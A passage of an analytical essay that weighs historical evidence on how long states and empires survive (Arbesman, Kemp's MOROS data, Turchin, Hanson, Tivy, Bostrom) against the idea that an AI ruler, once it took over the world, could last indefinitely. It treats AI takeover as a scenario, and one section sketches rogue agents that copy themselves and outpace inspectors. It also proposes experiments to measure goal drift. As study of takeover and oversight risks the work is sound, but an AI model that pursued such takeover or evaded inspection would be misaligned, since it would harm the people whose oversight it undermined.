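In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead that the risk of a state ending rises steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then stays about level. Scheffer is an ecologist, and the team used methods from research on ageing in living things.

Much of their data came from the Mortality of States index (MOROS), built by Luke Kemp, a collapse researcher on the team. The study used 324 states from it, dating from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and 291 more from Seshat. Kemp describes the work in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The researchers entered the earliest and latest plausible dates for each state's beginning and end. The rise in risk remained when they repeated the analysis without dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or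 quarrel over the succession.

A state's risk of ending levels off with age, unlike a person's risk of death, which keeps climbing. *The vulnerability of aging states* notes that some states could therefore last for millennia.

Scheffer's team suggest several reasons for the rise, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity (as in Tainter's theory) and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Lifespans alone cannot show which of these matters. Some support comes from two farming peoples that were not states, the early farmers of Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American south-west, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks in the period before a collapse. Ecologists treat slow recovery as a sign that a system is close to a tipping point. The Pueblo crises came around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average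 nearly two centuries apart, but that average is based on only three intervals, which range from 140 to 255 years.

Whether an empire's risk of collapse is constant or rising matters even if the average lifespan is the same. The table compares Arbesman's constant hazard with an invented one that climbs steadily from zero to 0.8% a year over two centuries and then stays there. The invented hazard gives an average lifespan of about 214 years, almost the same as his 220.

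| Age | Still standing, constant hazard | Still standing, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 80% | 95% |
| 200 years | 40% | 45% |
| 500 years | 10% | 4% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 0.07% |

If states become more likely to collapse as they age, a new ruler is safer for its first two centuries or so than Arbesman's figure implies, but less likely to last a thousand years.

### Why the studies disagree

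The simplest explanation is the number of cases. If the true risk in the first fifty years were half of Arbesman's constant rate, about four of 41 empires would end in those years, compared with eight if the risk were constant. Luck alone could easily account for that difference. Among 324 states the figures would be 35 and 66, a gap too large to attribute to luck. Arbesman's sample could therefore have missed a real rise in risk.

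Ciliberti's result for 168 empires is harder to dismiss in this way, and another analysis agrees with it. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Tony Harper compared Kemp's data on civilisations with the biologists' three types of survivorship curve and found a Type II curve, in which the risk of ending stays constant with age. Different analyses of Kemp's data have therefore found both ageing and no ageing. There is also some support for a falling hazard. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would mean that a dynasty became safer the longer it lasted.

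The rise in risk could also come from missing records. If 1,000 states faced Arbesman's constant hazard, about 203 would end within fifty years. If half of these left no trace, a historian's list would contain about 898 states, of which about 101, or 11%, ended in the first fifty years. In the next fifty years the list would show the true figure of 20%, so the risk would seem to have almost doubled although it never changed. If states that lasted one century were also somewhat less likely to be recorded than those that lasted two centuries, the apparent rise would be spread over a longer time, much like the one Scheffer's team found.

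Kemp's rules for inclusion have a similar effect. They count a government as a state only if it could work without relying on its ruler's charisma. This is reasonable, but it excludes realms that fell apart when their conqueror died, and so removes many of the shortest lifespans. The finding appears in both databases, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources for MOROS.

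Some very long-lived states are missing too. Kemp left out 30 political units because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. They include Elam, in ancient Iran, and the Venetian empire, which are both among the five longest-lived entries on Ciliberti's list.

Even with perfect data, the shape of a hazard curve would be hard to interpret. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, call the hazard rate an elusive concept despite its apparent simplicity. One reason is that a list may mix fragile states with sturdy ones. Suppose 50 states each have a constant hazard of 1% a year and another 50 each have 0.2%. The average hazard begins at 0.6%. After 200 years about 7 of the fragile states and 34 of the sturdy ones are left, and the average has fallen to about 0.33%, although no state has become safer. The plateau that Scheffer's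 team found could occur even if each state kept ageing after 200 years, provided the most fragile ones were dropping out.

### How the definition of an end changes the figures

In the simplest calculation, the hazard is the number of ends divided by the total years of rule, so it depends on what researchers count as an end. Rome's hazard is one end in 502 years if the empire ended in 476 and one in 1,479 years if it ended in 1453. Ciliberti's list treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as a single state and each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. He thinks this makes little difference to his overall result, and he may be right about the average, but this choice lengthens the Mediterranean lifespans and shortens the Chinese ones.

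MOROS has the same difficulty. According to Kemp, an entry may end with the collapse of a whole society, a coup, or a change of government such as Rome's shift from republic to empire. He wants later versions to separate these. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the database, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, so a successful coup does not count as an end. According to a University of Exeter press release on the study, some past societies came through crises and lived much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. Such a society raises or lowers the average lifespan depending on whether the compiler counted its reinvention as an end.

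Lifespan estimates also depend on how they treat states that still exist. Scheffer's team left out states after 1800, and Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) gives two reasons: some of these states have not ended yet, and modern states behave differently. The second is a good reason for caution about AI, which would be a bigger change than those that set modern states apart. The first is not decisive. Leaving out survivors makes lifespans look too short, and statisticians can include an unfinished case by recording that it has lasted *at least* so many years.

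Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives two more average lifespans, 326 years for all states and 155 years for "mega-empires" that covered more than a million square kilometres. The table shows what each average would imply if the hazard were constant.

| Sample | Average lifespan | Chance of 500 years | Chance of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, mega-empires | 155 years | 4% | 0.2% |
| Arbesman, 41 empires | 220 years | 10% | 1% |
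| Ciliberti, 168 empires | 298 years | 19% | 3% |
| Kemp, all states | 326 years | 22% | 5% |

The chance of lasting a thousand years is about thirty times higher in the bottom row than in the top one. Other data give a different impression from the low figure for mega-empires, which is tempting to use in forecasting the fall of a world ruler. *Cliopatria*, a database of political units since 3400 BC, includes nearly 700 that held at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least fifty years. Most of them, including the largest, lasted a few centuries. The fifty-year minimum may explain part of the difference, because it excludes conquests that quickly fell apart. There is no sign in either source that size made states last longer.

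### Extending the curve to a million years

With a constant hazard of 1/220 per year, the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10^1974. This number is not credible, because the calculation assumes that the pattern holds for 500 times as long as the longest-lived entries on Ciliberti's list, which lasted about 2,000 years.

The figure is unreliable because a small change in the assumptions can alter it enormously. Suppose one state in a thousand practically never ends. A list of 324 states would have a 72% chance of containing none of these exceptions, and its survival curve would then look just like one from a world without them. Yet the chance that a new state lasts a million years would be about 0.1%, nearly two thousand orders of magnitude higher. This doesn't make such states likely, but it means we cannot tell from a list of a few hundred states whether they are impossible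 or merely rare.

The curves are more useful for showing how much a lasting AI ruler would have to differ from past empires. For an even chance of surviving a million years, a ruler would need an average hazard of about 0.7 in a million per year, roughly 6,500 times lower than Arbesman's. A defender of lock-in has to explain what would reduce the hazard that much. Avoiding half of the dangers that empires faced would not be enough, since halving Arbesman's hazard gives an average lifespan of only 440 years.

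### The cycles of Turchin and Nefedov

Lifespans can be irregular even if there is a regular process inside each state. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Peter Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov argue that farming societies go through waves of growth and disorder that last two to three centuries. "Secular" here means lasting for centuries and has nothing to do with religion. The theory builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone on the breakdown of early modern states. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* names its three parts as the impoverishment of ordinary people, competition within the elite and a fiscal crisis of the state. They fit together roughly as follows:

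1. In peaceful times the population grows faster than the harvest. Land becomes scarce, wages fall and rents rise.
2. Landowners profit from high rents and cheap labour, so the elite grows in numbers and wealth.
3. There are eventually too many members of the elite for the available posts and estates. They compete more fiercely, and some of them lead discontented commoners against the government.
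4. The state spends more on its army and on rewards for the elite, while impoverished peasants can pay less tax. It runs out of money and loses control.
5. Civil war, famine and disease reduce the population and the elite. Land becomes plentiful again, and growth resumes.

Turchin and Nefedov looked for this sequence in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome, studying two cycles in each, and tried to measure each step. For Rome they used hoards of buried coins as a sign of civil war, because owners who were killed or driven out could not retrieve them. Measuring the steps is a great improvement on theories of rise and decline that rely on the author's impressions. Each step is also plausible on its own.

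The cycles themselves are less certain. There are only eight cases, and they come from countries with good records. The cycles range from about 160 years in Muscovy to more than 330 in medieval England, so a historian has some freedom to decide where each begins and ends. Random events can also look like cycles. In 1927 the economist Eugen Slutsky showed that adding up random numbers in a moving window produces waves that look surprisingly regular. If a famine or a war affects a society for several decades, its history will have ups and downs even without an underlying cycle.

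The Black Death is the most important disputed case because it is the turning point of the medieval cycles in England and France. If it was an outside accident, it cannot be evidence for an internal rhythm. Defenders of the theory can reply that crowding, poverty and trade made the population more vulnerable, which may be partly true. But the plague also killed vast numbers of people in regions that were at different stages of their own histories.

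Lifespan data can't settle the matter. Turchin has written that a typical imperial nation lives through two, three or four secular cycles. At two to three centuries each, that allows lifespans of 400 to 1,200 years, and a state might also break up in its first crisis. In Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), Andrew Curry says that Kemp's figure of about 200 years agrees with Turchin's window of 100 to 300 years, which may not be surprising, since both draw on Seshat. That window is also wide enough to include Arbesman's 220 years and Ciliberti's 298.

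### Kennedy on the great powers

The best test of a theory about rise and decline is its author's own forecast. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers the five centuries from 1500, the British historian Paul Kennedy argued that military power follows relative economic strength after a delay. A leading state takes on commitments around the world, other economies grow faster, and the leader then spends more on defence to protect its position, which leaves less for investment. He called the result "imperial overstretch".

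In the last chapter he applied this to his own day, with many reservations. He expected the United States to decline relative to other countries and advised its leaders to manage the decline gradually. He thought Japan would probably become much more powerful economically. He saw deep problems in the Soviet economy but warned against assuming that the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, four years after the book appeared. Japan's stock market crashed in 1990, and decades of slow growth followed. The United States became the only superpower and cut its military spending to about 3% of national income by the end of the decade. Kennedy did better on China, whose rise he expected. In 2002 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that no earlier power had been so far ahead of its rivals. In 2009, after the financial crisis, he changed his view again and argued in the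 *Wall Street Journal* that American power was waning.

Kennedy's theory arguably fitted the Soviet Union better than any other state, since the Soviets combined enormous military spending with a weak economy. Overstretch could identify a country in trouble, but not whether it had four years left or forty. In *Bound to Lead* (1990), the political scientist Joseph Nye objected that Kennedy's starting point for the United States was misleading. Most rival economies were in ruins in 1945, so the American share of world output was bound to fall as they recovered. The same problem affects anyone who measures an empire's decline from its peak.

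Some writers forecast the Soviet collapse. The French scholar Emmanuel Todd did so in 1976, partly because the infant death rate was rising, which suggested failures that official statistics hid. The dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in 1970 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and expected a war with China to destroy it. That war did not happen, and the collapse came seven years after 1984. Such successes are easy to find afterwards, because people remember the forecasters who turned out to be right.

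### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Turchin made a more precise forecast than Kennedy. In a short 2010 letter to *Nature*, he predicted growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. He pointed to stagnating wages, growing inequality, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt, which correspond to the three parts of the theory behind *Secular Cycles*. He also noted that unrest in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might be due around 2020.

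His later formula for political stress in the United States multiplies the potential for mass unrest, the potential for conflict within the elite, and the financial distress of the state. Doubling all three therefore makes the stress eight times greater, while a low value for any one of them holds down the result.

Turchin and the historian Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in 2020 and found that riots and demonstrations against the government had become much more common during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. The largest American protests in decades followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Turchin had published the forecast in 2010, so this is a real success and better than most forecasts drawn from history.

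Turchin's forecast is still only one success, and it was vague. He did not say in the letter how much unrest would count as a failure, and he added that societies could avert disaster, so he could also have explained a calm decade. The 50-year rhythm rests on three peaks, and he needed a special reason for the lack of one around 1820. The coronavirus pandemic, which he could not have foreseen, may have added to the unrest of 2020. If serious unrest happens in about one decade in three anyway, a single correct forecast can at most triple the odds in favour of the theory. The forecast also concerned riots, not the end of a state, and the United States government survived.

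### *Goliath's Curse* and AI

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* draws lessons from the lifespans of states. Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour, mainly through authority and violence. The Roman Empire was the political centre of a Goliath that also included the power of masters over slaves and of men over women. Kemp writes that every state in history has eventually ended, but that most ended without their society collapsing. He also claims that Goliaths "contain the seeds of their own demise".

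The argument from precedent depends on that claim, which places the cause of failure inside the hierarchy itself. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that allow Goliaths to grow: resources that rulers can easily seize and store, weapons that a few people can monopolise, and land that is hard to leave. By these standards a world under AI rule would be an extreme Goliath, because its subjects would have nowhere else to go and the ruler could monopolise the most powerful weapons. Kemp thinks that such concentrated power hides weaknesses. But the three conditions explain how domination begins and why people cannot escape it, so a ruler that fully met all three might also be unusually hard to remove.

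The rise in risk over two centuries only partly supports Kemp's view. Risk would rise if hierarchies decayed from within, but it would also appear to rise if short-lived states left fewer records. Kemp and his colleagues propose growing inequality and competition within the elite as causes, but nobody has tested these hypotheses across the whole database.

Kemp's own discussion of AI is mostly about a different danger. In the introduction he lists AI with nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases as threats to today's global society, though he calls the newer technological threats more hypothetical. He mentions a 2023 statement by hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies warning that AI might cause human extinction. He thinks building controllable AI systems would be useful but short-sighted as a solution on its own. He compares it to the nuclear reductions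 that began in the 1980s, which cut stockpiles by about 80% but did not prevent new arms races over algorithms and killer drones. He sees the underlying problem as rivalry between powerful states and companies, which pushes them to build dangerous things.

This argument is about how AI might help bring down the present system. A singleton would come after the race had ended and no rivals were left, while the averages of 155 and 326 years come from states that almost always had rivals.

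## How imperial decline is used against the idea of a lasting AI ruler

Anyone who expects an AI ruler to fall has to name a cause that would still operate without rivals. Popular essays usually blame arrogance. Robin Hanson blames a gradual loss of flexibility, and Wolf Tivy's essay *God Hates Singletons* blames factions. Hanson's and Tivy's arguments have to pass the same five steps as any other.

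### The claim that every empire falls

*The coming fall of the AI empire*, an opinion column by a British writer in the Oman Observer, makes the argument from precedent in its plainest form. The columnist starts from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI may already be conscious, and infers that machines could govern the next great empire. In the columnist's account of the British and Roman empires, conviction turned into arrogance, which blinded the rulers to the resentment they caused. The columnist expects an AI empire to fall the same way and asks only how long it would take.

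A forecast needs to answer that question, and the column doesn't. Colonial resentment is also an incomplete explanation, because it existed long before Indian independence. The columnist adds that two world wars had drained Britain's strength, but that cause depends on Britain having rivals. The column then shifts from a conscious machine that governs, to corporations that shape the world, to investors who will regret their spending, though investors could lose everything even if no AI ruler ever existed.

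Westenberg, whose essay is about AI companies, treats the decline of firms and empires as one pattern. In 2007 BlackBerry's maker, Research In Motion, had about half of the American smartphone market, and Nokia at its peak had about 40% of the world market for mobile phones. Westenberg expects AI companies to repeat "the BlackBerry mistake" or "the Roman mistake", and regards both as results of concentrated power. But BlackBerry declined because its customers bought other phones, and the subjects of a world ruler would have no other ruler to choose.

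Westenberg also relies on the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who argued that successful firms fail to respond to new products because doing so would damage their existing business. Not responding is often sensible at the time. The more a firm earns from its current products, the more it loses by experimenting, so newcomers with little to lose do most of the experimenting, and occasionally one succeeds. The theory explains why leaders change in a competitive market, but a ruler with no newcomers to face could stop experimenting and still remain in power for a very long time.

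The Nokia example contains a better argument. Nokia's middle managers were so afraid of their superiors that they stopped passing on bad news about competitors. A ruler can lose touch with reality this way even without rivals, and so could an AI ruler that depended on reports from other AI systems that had learned to please it. However, this ignorance would be fatal only if the ruler also faced something dangerous.

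In *Decolonizing the Future*, a Tech Policy Press interview about her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao calls each AI company an empire. She is describing how the companies behave, including each one's claim to be morally superior to the others, rather than making a forecast. Empires in her sense have rivals by definition, so we can learn little from her comparison about a ruler without rivals.

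### Hanson's evidence that systems rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares systems that improve with age, such as the biosphere and competitive industries, with systems that decay, such as individual organisms, software, legal codes, firms and empires. He asks which group a world government would belong to.

Hanson thinks we understand rot best in software, which he worked on for nine years. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he describes the process roughly as follows:

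1. Engineers build a program from separate parts, so that they can change one without changing the others.
2. New hardware or new customer demands call for changes that affect several parts at once.
3. After each such change, the parts have to match one another, so the next change costs more.
4. Eventually it is cheaper to write a new program.

Rot in Hanson's sense means that a system has become harder to change usefully, though its file may be identical to the original. Engineers can clean up a program's structure, which is called refactoring, but he thinks this only postpones the end. When Callard asked why engineers don't make changes that leave the parts independent, he called it a deep question and admitted that he had no good answer. So he is relying more on long experience of a pattern than on an explanation of it.

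The evidence for the other systems is more mixed. The table lists what Hanson thinks gets worse with age alongside whether an older system is more likely to end, which is what matters for a forecast.

| System | What gets worse with age | Does the risk of ending rise with age? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Changes cost more | Yes, in Hanson's view |
| Legal codes | Rules become more complex and dependent on each other | Unclear |
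| Firms | Growth slows | No |
| Empires | Growth turns into decline | Studies disagree |

Hanson reports that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age. In Overcoming Bias' *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he distinguishes decay from death and notes that a system with a constant chance of death can die without decaying. By that standard, firms' constant death rate is evidence against rot. He still counts firms as rotting because old ones grow more slowly, but a firm that already has most of its market has few customers left to win. Similarly, a world ruler would have no territory left to gain from the day it took power, but that would not be a fall.

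Legal codes raise a different problem. The emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised in the sixth century. Napoleon later adapted the result, and European conquests spread it around the world, so Justinian's law outlived his state by centuries. A legal system that becomes ever harder to change may be inefficient, but it is also close to what people who worry about lock-in fear. If an AI ruler's rot took the form of rigidity, its values could become more permanent, at least until the world changed too much for the ruler to cope.

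For empires, Hanson cites *Secular Cycles* and the study by Scheffer's team, neither of which settles whether the risk rises with age. He also makes his own argument in *Civs Rot* on Overcoming Bias. Historians usually pick out a civilisation when it was rich, unified and growing, and find that its region was poorer and more divided both before and after. Hanson accepts that choosing an impressive period explains why the time before it looks worse. But he thinks this choice cannot explain the decline afterwards, so something, which he calls culture, must have gone bad.

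It is a mistake to infer internal decay from a great civilisation's decline. If someone writes down twenty random numbers and picks the largest, the numbers on both sides of it will be smaller. Similarly, what comes before and after a civilisation chosen for its greatness will tend to be less impressive, even if nothing inside it decayed. Luck is unlikely to be the whole story, since conquest brings land and soldiers that make the next conquest easier. Something must have offset that advantage, or the first large states would have absorbed all the others, but the pattern of rise and fall doesn't show that it was internal decay.

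Hanson's choice of systems also matters. He knows of no data on whether cities, nations or languages age. One reader's comment on Overcoming Bias suggests that religions last for thousands of years because nobody manages them closely, and another suggests that cities keep working while the kingdoms around them collapse. Someone else replies that if a city's people, buildings and government have all changed, only the place has lasted. As with Rome, whether a city has lasted depends on what counts as an end.

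### Whether AI systems would grow old

If AI systems are software, Hanson's best example, the decay of software, applies to them more directly than the fall of Rome does. In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, the computer scientist Lemire (2015) says he thinks old programs stop working because people stop updating them, whereas Hanson thinks the updates themselves do the damage. Lemire's counterexamples include Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds wrote for personal computers of the early 1990s. Programmers have updated it heavily ever since, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones.

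Hanson replies in *Why Does Software Rot?* (Overcoming Bias) that such software lasts because its core structure, or architecture, never had to change. Programmers can add content to an architecture for decades, but the more they add, the harder it becomes to replace the architecture when conditions require a different one. The distinction is sensible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because he can explain any long-lived program by saying that its architecture suited its task. To forecast anything about an AI ruler, he would have to say in advance which changes in the world would require a new architecture.

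Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data and contain relatively little handwritten structure. A reader of Overcoming Bias objects that such networks therefore shouldn't rot like ordinary software, and that human brains improve for decades on widely varied tasks until their cells age. Hanson thinks machine learning systems trained in one area are usually harder to train in a very different one.

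Experiments give him some support. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than much simpler ones. So networks can lose flexibility without physical ageing, though in this case the researchers largely prevented the loss with a minor change to training, continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units.

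An AI ruler could also replace its ageing parts by training a new system whenever the old one became rigid. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined something similar in a society of emulated human brains. He guessed that each emulation would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and that copies of fresh scans of young people would replace it, so the society would outlast each mind in it. For an AI ruler, the risk would be that the new system had different goals.

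Hanson recognises one natural exception to rot. Some species that can live in many environments seem to stay adaptable over very long periods, and he suspects this has required large, continuing evolutionary sacrifices. In Overcoming Bias' *The Modern Mind's Fatal Flaw*, he calls Darwinian evolution the only force that has ever resisted decay, because it replaces rotten versions with less rotten ones. A world with a single ruler would have no competing versions unless the ruler created them.

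### A ruler without outside enemies

Hanson has argued that organisations tend to grow past their most useful size, a tendency he calls empire bias. On Overcoming Bias he gives signs of it in business, where the largest firms are less profitable and mergers usually lose money. He thinks managers want more subordinates, and more control over them, because both raise their status. States should be worse than firms for four reasons:

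- A firm that loses money is soon in danger, but a state can be inefficient for much longer before war or revolt threatens it.
- A state avoids war and revolt less by being useful than by securing loyalty, which a larger empire helps it do.
- Voters and elites underestimate the costs of large organisations.
- People gain status by supporting imperial policies, even policies that hurt them.

A world government would be even worse, because it would face little danger of war and no comparison with more productive outsiders. Hanson thinks that the Soviet Union collapsed because its citizens could see that the West produced more, and that a worldwide Soviet Union would have avoided this embarrassment. If so, empire bias predicts that a world government would be wasteful, but not that it would be short-lived.

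The next day he wrote on Overcoming Bias that a world government, having no outside threats, could more easily preserve itself even if it was harmful, so a bad one might become locked in. But he expected a first attempt at world government to end badly. It would promise too much, attract less loyalty than nations that feel united against foreigners, and probably underestimate local complaints. People would then vow never to try again. That ending assumes that the discontented could still remove the government, and complaints alone would not be enough to remove a ruler that controlled all the weapons.

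Hanson's pessimism about world government applies mainly to the forms of government that exist now. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers futarchy, his proposal that people choose goals politically and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He worries that a world government using futarchy to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be quite good at preventing rivals while humanity shrank towards extinction. An AI ruler that had taken over the world would presumably be competent too, so it would seem closer to this case than to existing governments.

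In Palladium, Tivy disagrees with the premise that a ruler is safer without enemies. He argues that AI systems would divide into factions for the same reasons governments do. A ruler unsure which technology to rely on has to build several and compare them, and the parts responsible for each will then compete for space and resources. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities also have their own interests, even when they agree on ultimate values. War between the parts would destroy any values that did not help them win, so the ruler would lose both its unity and its goals.

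Roman history offers some support. The historian Sallust thought fear of Carthage had kept Roman politicians in check, and ambition and greed took over once Rome had destroyed the city in 146 BC. Thirteen years later a mob of senators killed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus, and a century of political violence followed. But Rome kept conquering territory during that century, and although the fighting destroyed the republic, emperors then ruled in the West for another 500 years. Enemies did not reliably unite Rome either. In the early fifth century the government in Italy was fighting a usurper while invaders crossed Gaul.

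Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns comes closer to a state without outside enemies. From the late 1630s the shoguns restricted foreign contact, and for more than two hundred years Japan had no major foreign or civil war. Potential factions existed throughout, since about 260 lords governed their own domains and had their own soldiers. Some of them overthrew the shogunate in 1868, after American warships had forced the country to open its ports. Japan is a single case chosen for its long peace, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such a peace lasts. It shows that factions can remain quiet for centuries without a foreign threat, and that outsiders can disrupt that peace.

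We have good reason to expect factions in large human states. An official in a small, threatened state does well only if the state survives, but in a large, secure one, an official's career depends more on defeating colleagues. This is why the emperors Goldsworthy describes divided the commands of successful generals, who were a greater personal danger to them than the loss of a distant province. Supervision also gets harder as the number of people grows, because reports pass through more layers and lose detail at each one.

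An AI ruler might escape much of this. Copies of one system could exchange information far faster than people can, and copies with the same goals would gain nothing by competing for promotion. Tivy's examples depend on the parts caring more about their own projects than about the ruler's goals. If they cared only about the ruler's goals, a disagreement over technology would be about facts, and better evidence could settle it. The main question is whether copies would keep the same goals after doing different work for a long time.

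### The mathematical and theological parts of the Palladium essay

Tivy thinks mathematics may explain why no mind or state has ever become fully unified. He points to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their goals. He says the attempt failed because of results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

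Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. This causes a difficulty for an AI system that wants to build a successor:

1. The AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe.
2. It wants a successor that follows the same rule in the same formal system.
3. To trust the successor in general, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
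4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove this for every possible action, because it would then have to prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

The theorem rules out one kind of certainty, but it does not show that successors will change their goals. An AI could have very good reasons to trust a successor without a general proof. Human institutions cannot prove their own reliability either, and some have lasted for centuries.

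Tivy's example of two AI systems that read each other's code is a poor choice, because Löb's theorem can help such systems cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Suppose two copies meet. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Their proof system can therefore prove "if mutual cooperation is provable, it happens", and by Löb's theorem it can prove that mutual cooperation happens. Real systems may not be able to read each other's code accurately or have time to search for proofs, but the theorem does not force them into conflict.

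Tivy's theological argument is about whether we should want a singleton, and has little bearing on whether one would last. He suggests that the process that created us, which he is willing to call God, may be good, and that war, death and politics are part of it because they prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Someone could accept this and still expect a singleton to last ten thousand years. Tivy also doesn't present the failure of singletons as comforting, because he expects AGI, if it works, to cause human extinction anyway, with many competing successors instead of one ruler.

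### Why no empire took over the world

History may also count against a singleton ever forming. The usual explanation is that weaker states combine against the strongest. Suppose one state has a strength of 30 and each of its five rivals has 14. The leader can defeat any one of them, but their combined strength is 70. European states formed coalitions of this kind against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

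A coalition has to act before the leader outgrows it. If the leader in this example grows by 10% a year and its rivals by 7%, the leader will be as strong as all five rivals combined after about 31 years. Ancient states, whose messengers travelled by horse or ship, often united too late or not at all, so internal disorder probably did more than coalitions to stop early empires from growing. If AI systems improved much faster than economies grow, a coalition could have far less time to act, although AI rivals could also negotiate faster.

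The balance of power argument is about how hard it is to become a singleton. A ruler that had overcome every possible coalition would no longer face one, so the argument is little help in predicting how long its rule would last. The exception is a singleton formed by agreement between several powerful AI systems. The old rivals would still exist inside it, and each would have reason to watch for another becoming too strong.

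### What decay in an AI ruler would look like

Even without foreign rivals, a ruler could plausibly become too rigid to cope with change, or its parts could develop conflicting goals. Guarding against both is difficult. Hanson's remedy for rigidity is competition between versions of the ruler, but versions with different goals could become the factions Tivy describes. A ruler could test new versions in isolation and release only the best, but the part that chose between them would never face competition and could become rigid too.

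Both dangers are smaller for a ruler that does little. Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global governance very simple, with few dependencies between its parts. Bostrom's example of a singleton that enforces only a few background conditions would be close to this, and the argument from rot is weakest against it.

Conflicting goals could spread among a ruler's AI agents for a long time before anyone noticed. If one in a million agents diverted some resources to copying itself, and such agents therefore multiplied 1% a month faster than the rest, they would make up 1% of all agents after 77 years and half after another 39. If inspectors removed slightly more than 1% of them each month, they would never spread. The outcome depends on whether supervision remains effective, including when some of the inspectors are such agents themselves.

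Researchers could look for both mechanisms in AI systems long before any system ruled. To test for rigidity, they could repeatedly update one system, build a new one at intervals, and compare how much training each needs to learn the same unfamiliar task. If Hanson is right, the gap should widen as the updated system ages, and refactoring should only slow this down. To test Tivy's claim, they could let many copies of a system share limited resources for a long time, with an opponent in only some trials. If he is right, the copies should conflict more when they have no opponent.

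Researchers could also let each generation of a system train the next and measure whether its goals change. A change would be strong evidence of decay, but ten handovers without one would be only weak evidence of permanence. Even if each handover had a one-in-five chance of changing the goals, all ten would leave them unchanged about 11% of the time.

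## How imperial history is used to argue that AI rule could last

People who think AI rule could last also draw on history. Some extrapolate from the growth of political units over thousands of years. Others rely on the argument from causes.

### Bostrom's trend towards larger political units

Bostrom sees a trend towards higher levels of social organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies. He writes that if the trend continues, it points to the creation of a singleton. In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and 157 in his own day, and projected that only one would remain by about AD 2300.

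The number of political units does not always fall. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because the European colonial empires and the Soviet Union broke up. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of city and empire sizes since the Bronze Age, accepts that political units have become larger and fewer in the long run, and argues that decolonisation has partly hidden this trend. But it also finds that every system of neighbouring powers swings between more and less centralisation as its largest members rise and fall. A related paper, *Explanations of scale changes in settlement and polity sizes*, attributes the long-run growth to occasional surges in scale. In the normal cycle, the largest unit in each region peaks and then declines.

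The largest political unit can keep getting larger over time even though each one breaks up. Suppose three empires in turn hold 10%, 20% and 40% of a continent, and each breaks up before the next one forms. The trend in size suggests that an empire will soon hold the whole continent, but the repeated break-ups suggest that this empire will break up too. Bostrom's list leaves out the break-ups because it names types of political unit, and a type such as the city-state can last for thousands of years while nearly every example of it disappears.

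Even the growth of political units has been less steady than Bostrom's list suggests. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Qing China had about 37% of the world's people in 1820, and no state has come close to that share since. India, the most populous country today, has less than a fifth. Russia, the largest by area, has about 11% of the land, less than half the British Empire's share at its peak. The list also ends with international bodies, which are not states. The United Nations cannot tax anyone or stop a member from leaving, so its existence is weak evidence that a single power is forming above the states.

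Bostrom could accept all this and still be right about the future. If neighbours drive the cycle of rise and fall, the cycle could stop the first time someone ruled the whole world, because that ruler would have no neighbours. His suggestion that a singleton might last also depends on technologies such as surveillance rather than on the trend, and he notes that other technologies, such as cryptography, might make centralised control harder.

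*AGI and Lock-in* argues for eventual stability without relying on a trend. If there is a fixed chance each year that the world enters a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99.99% within ten thousand. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that there are political arrangements the world could not escape, and no empire has been one.

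### Foreign intervention

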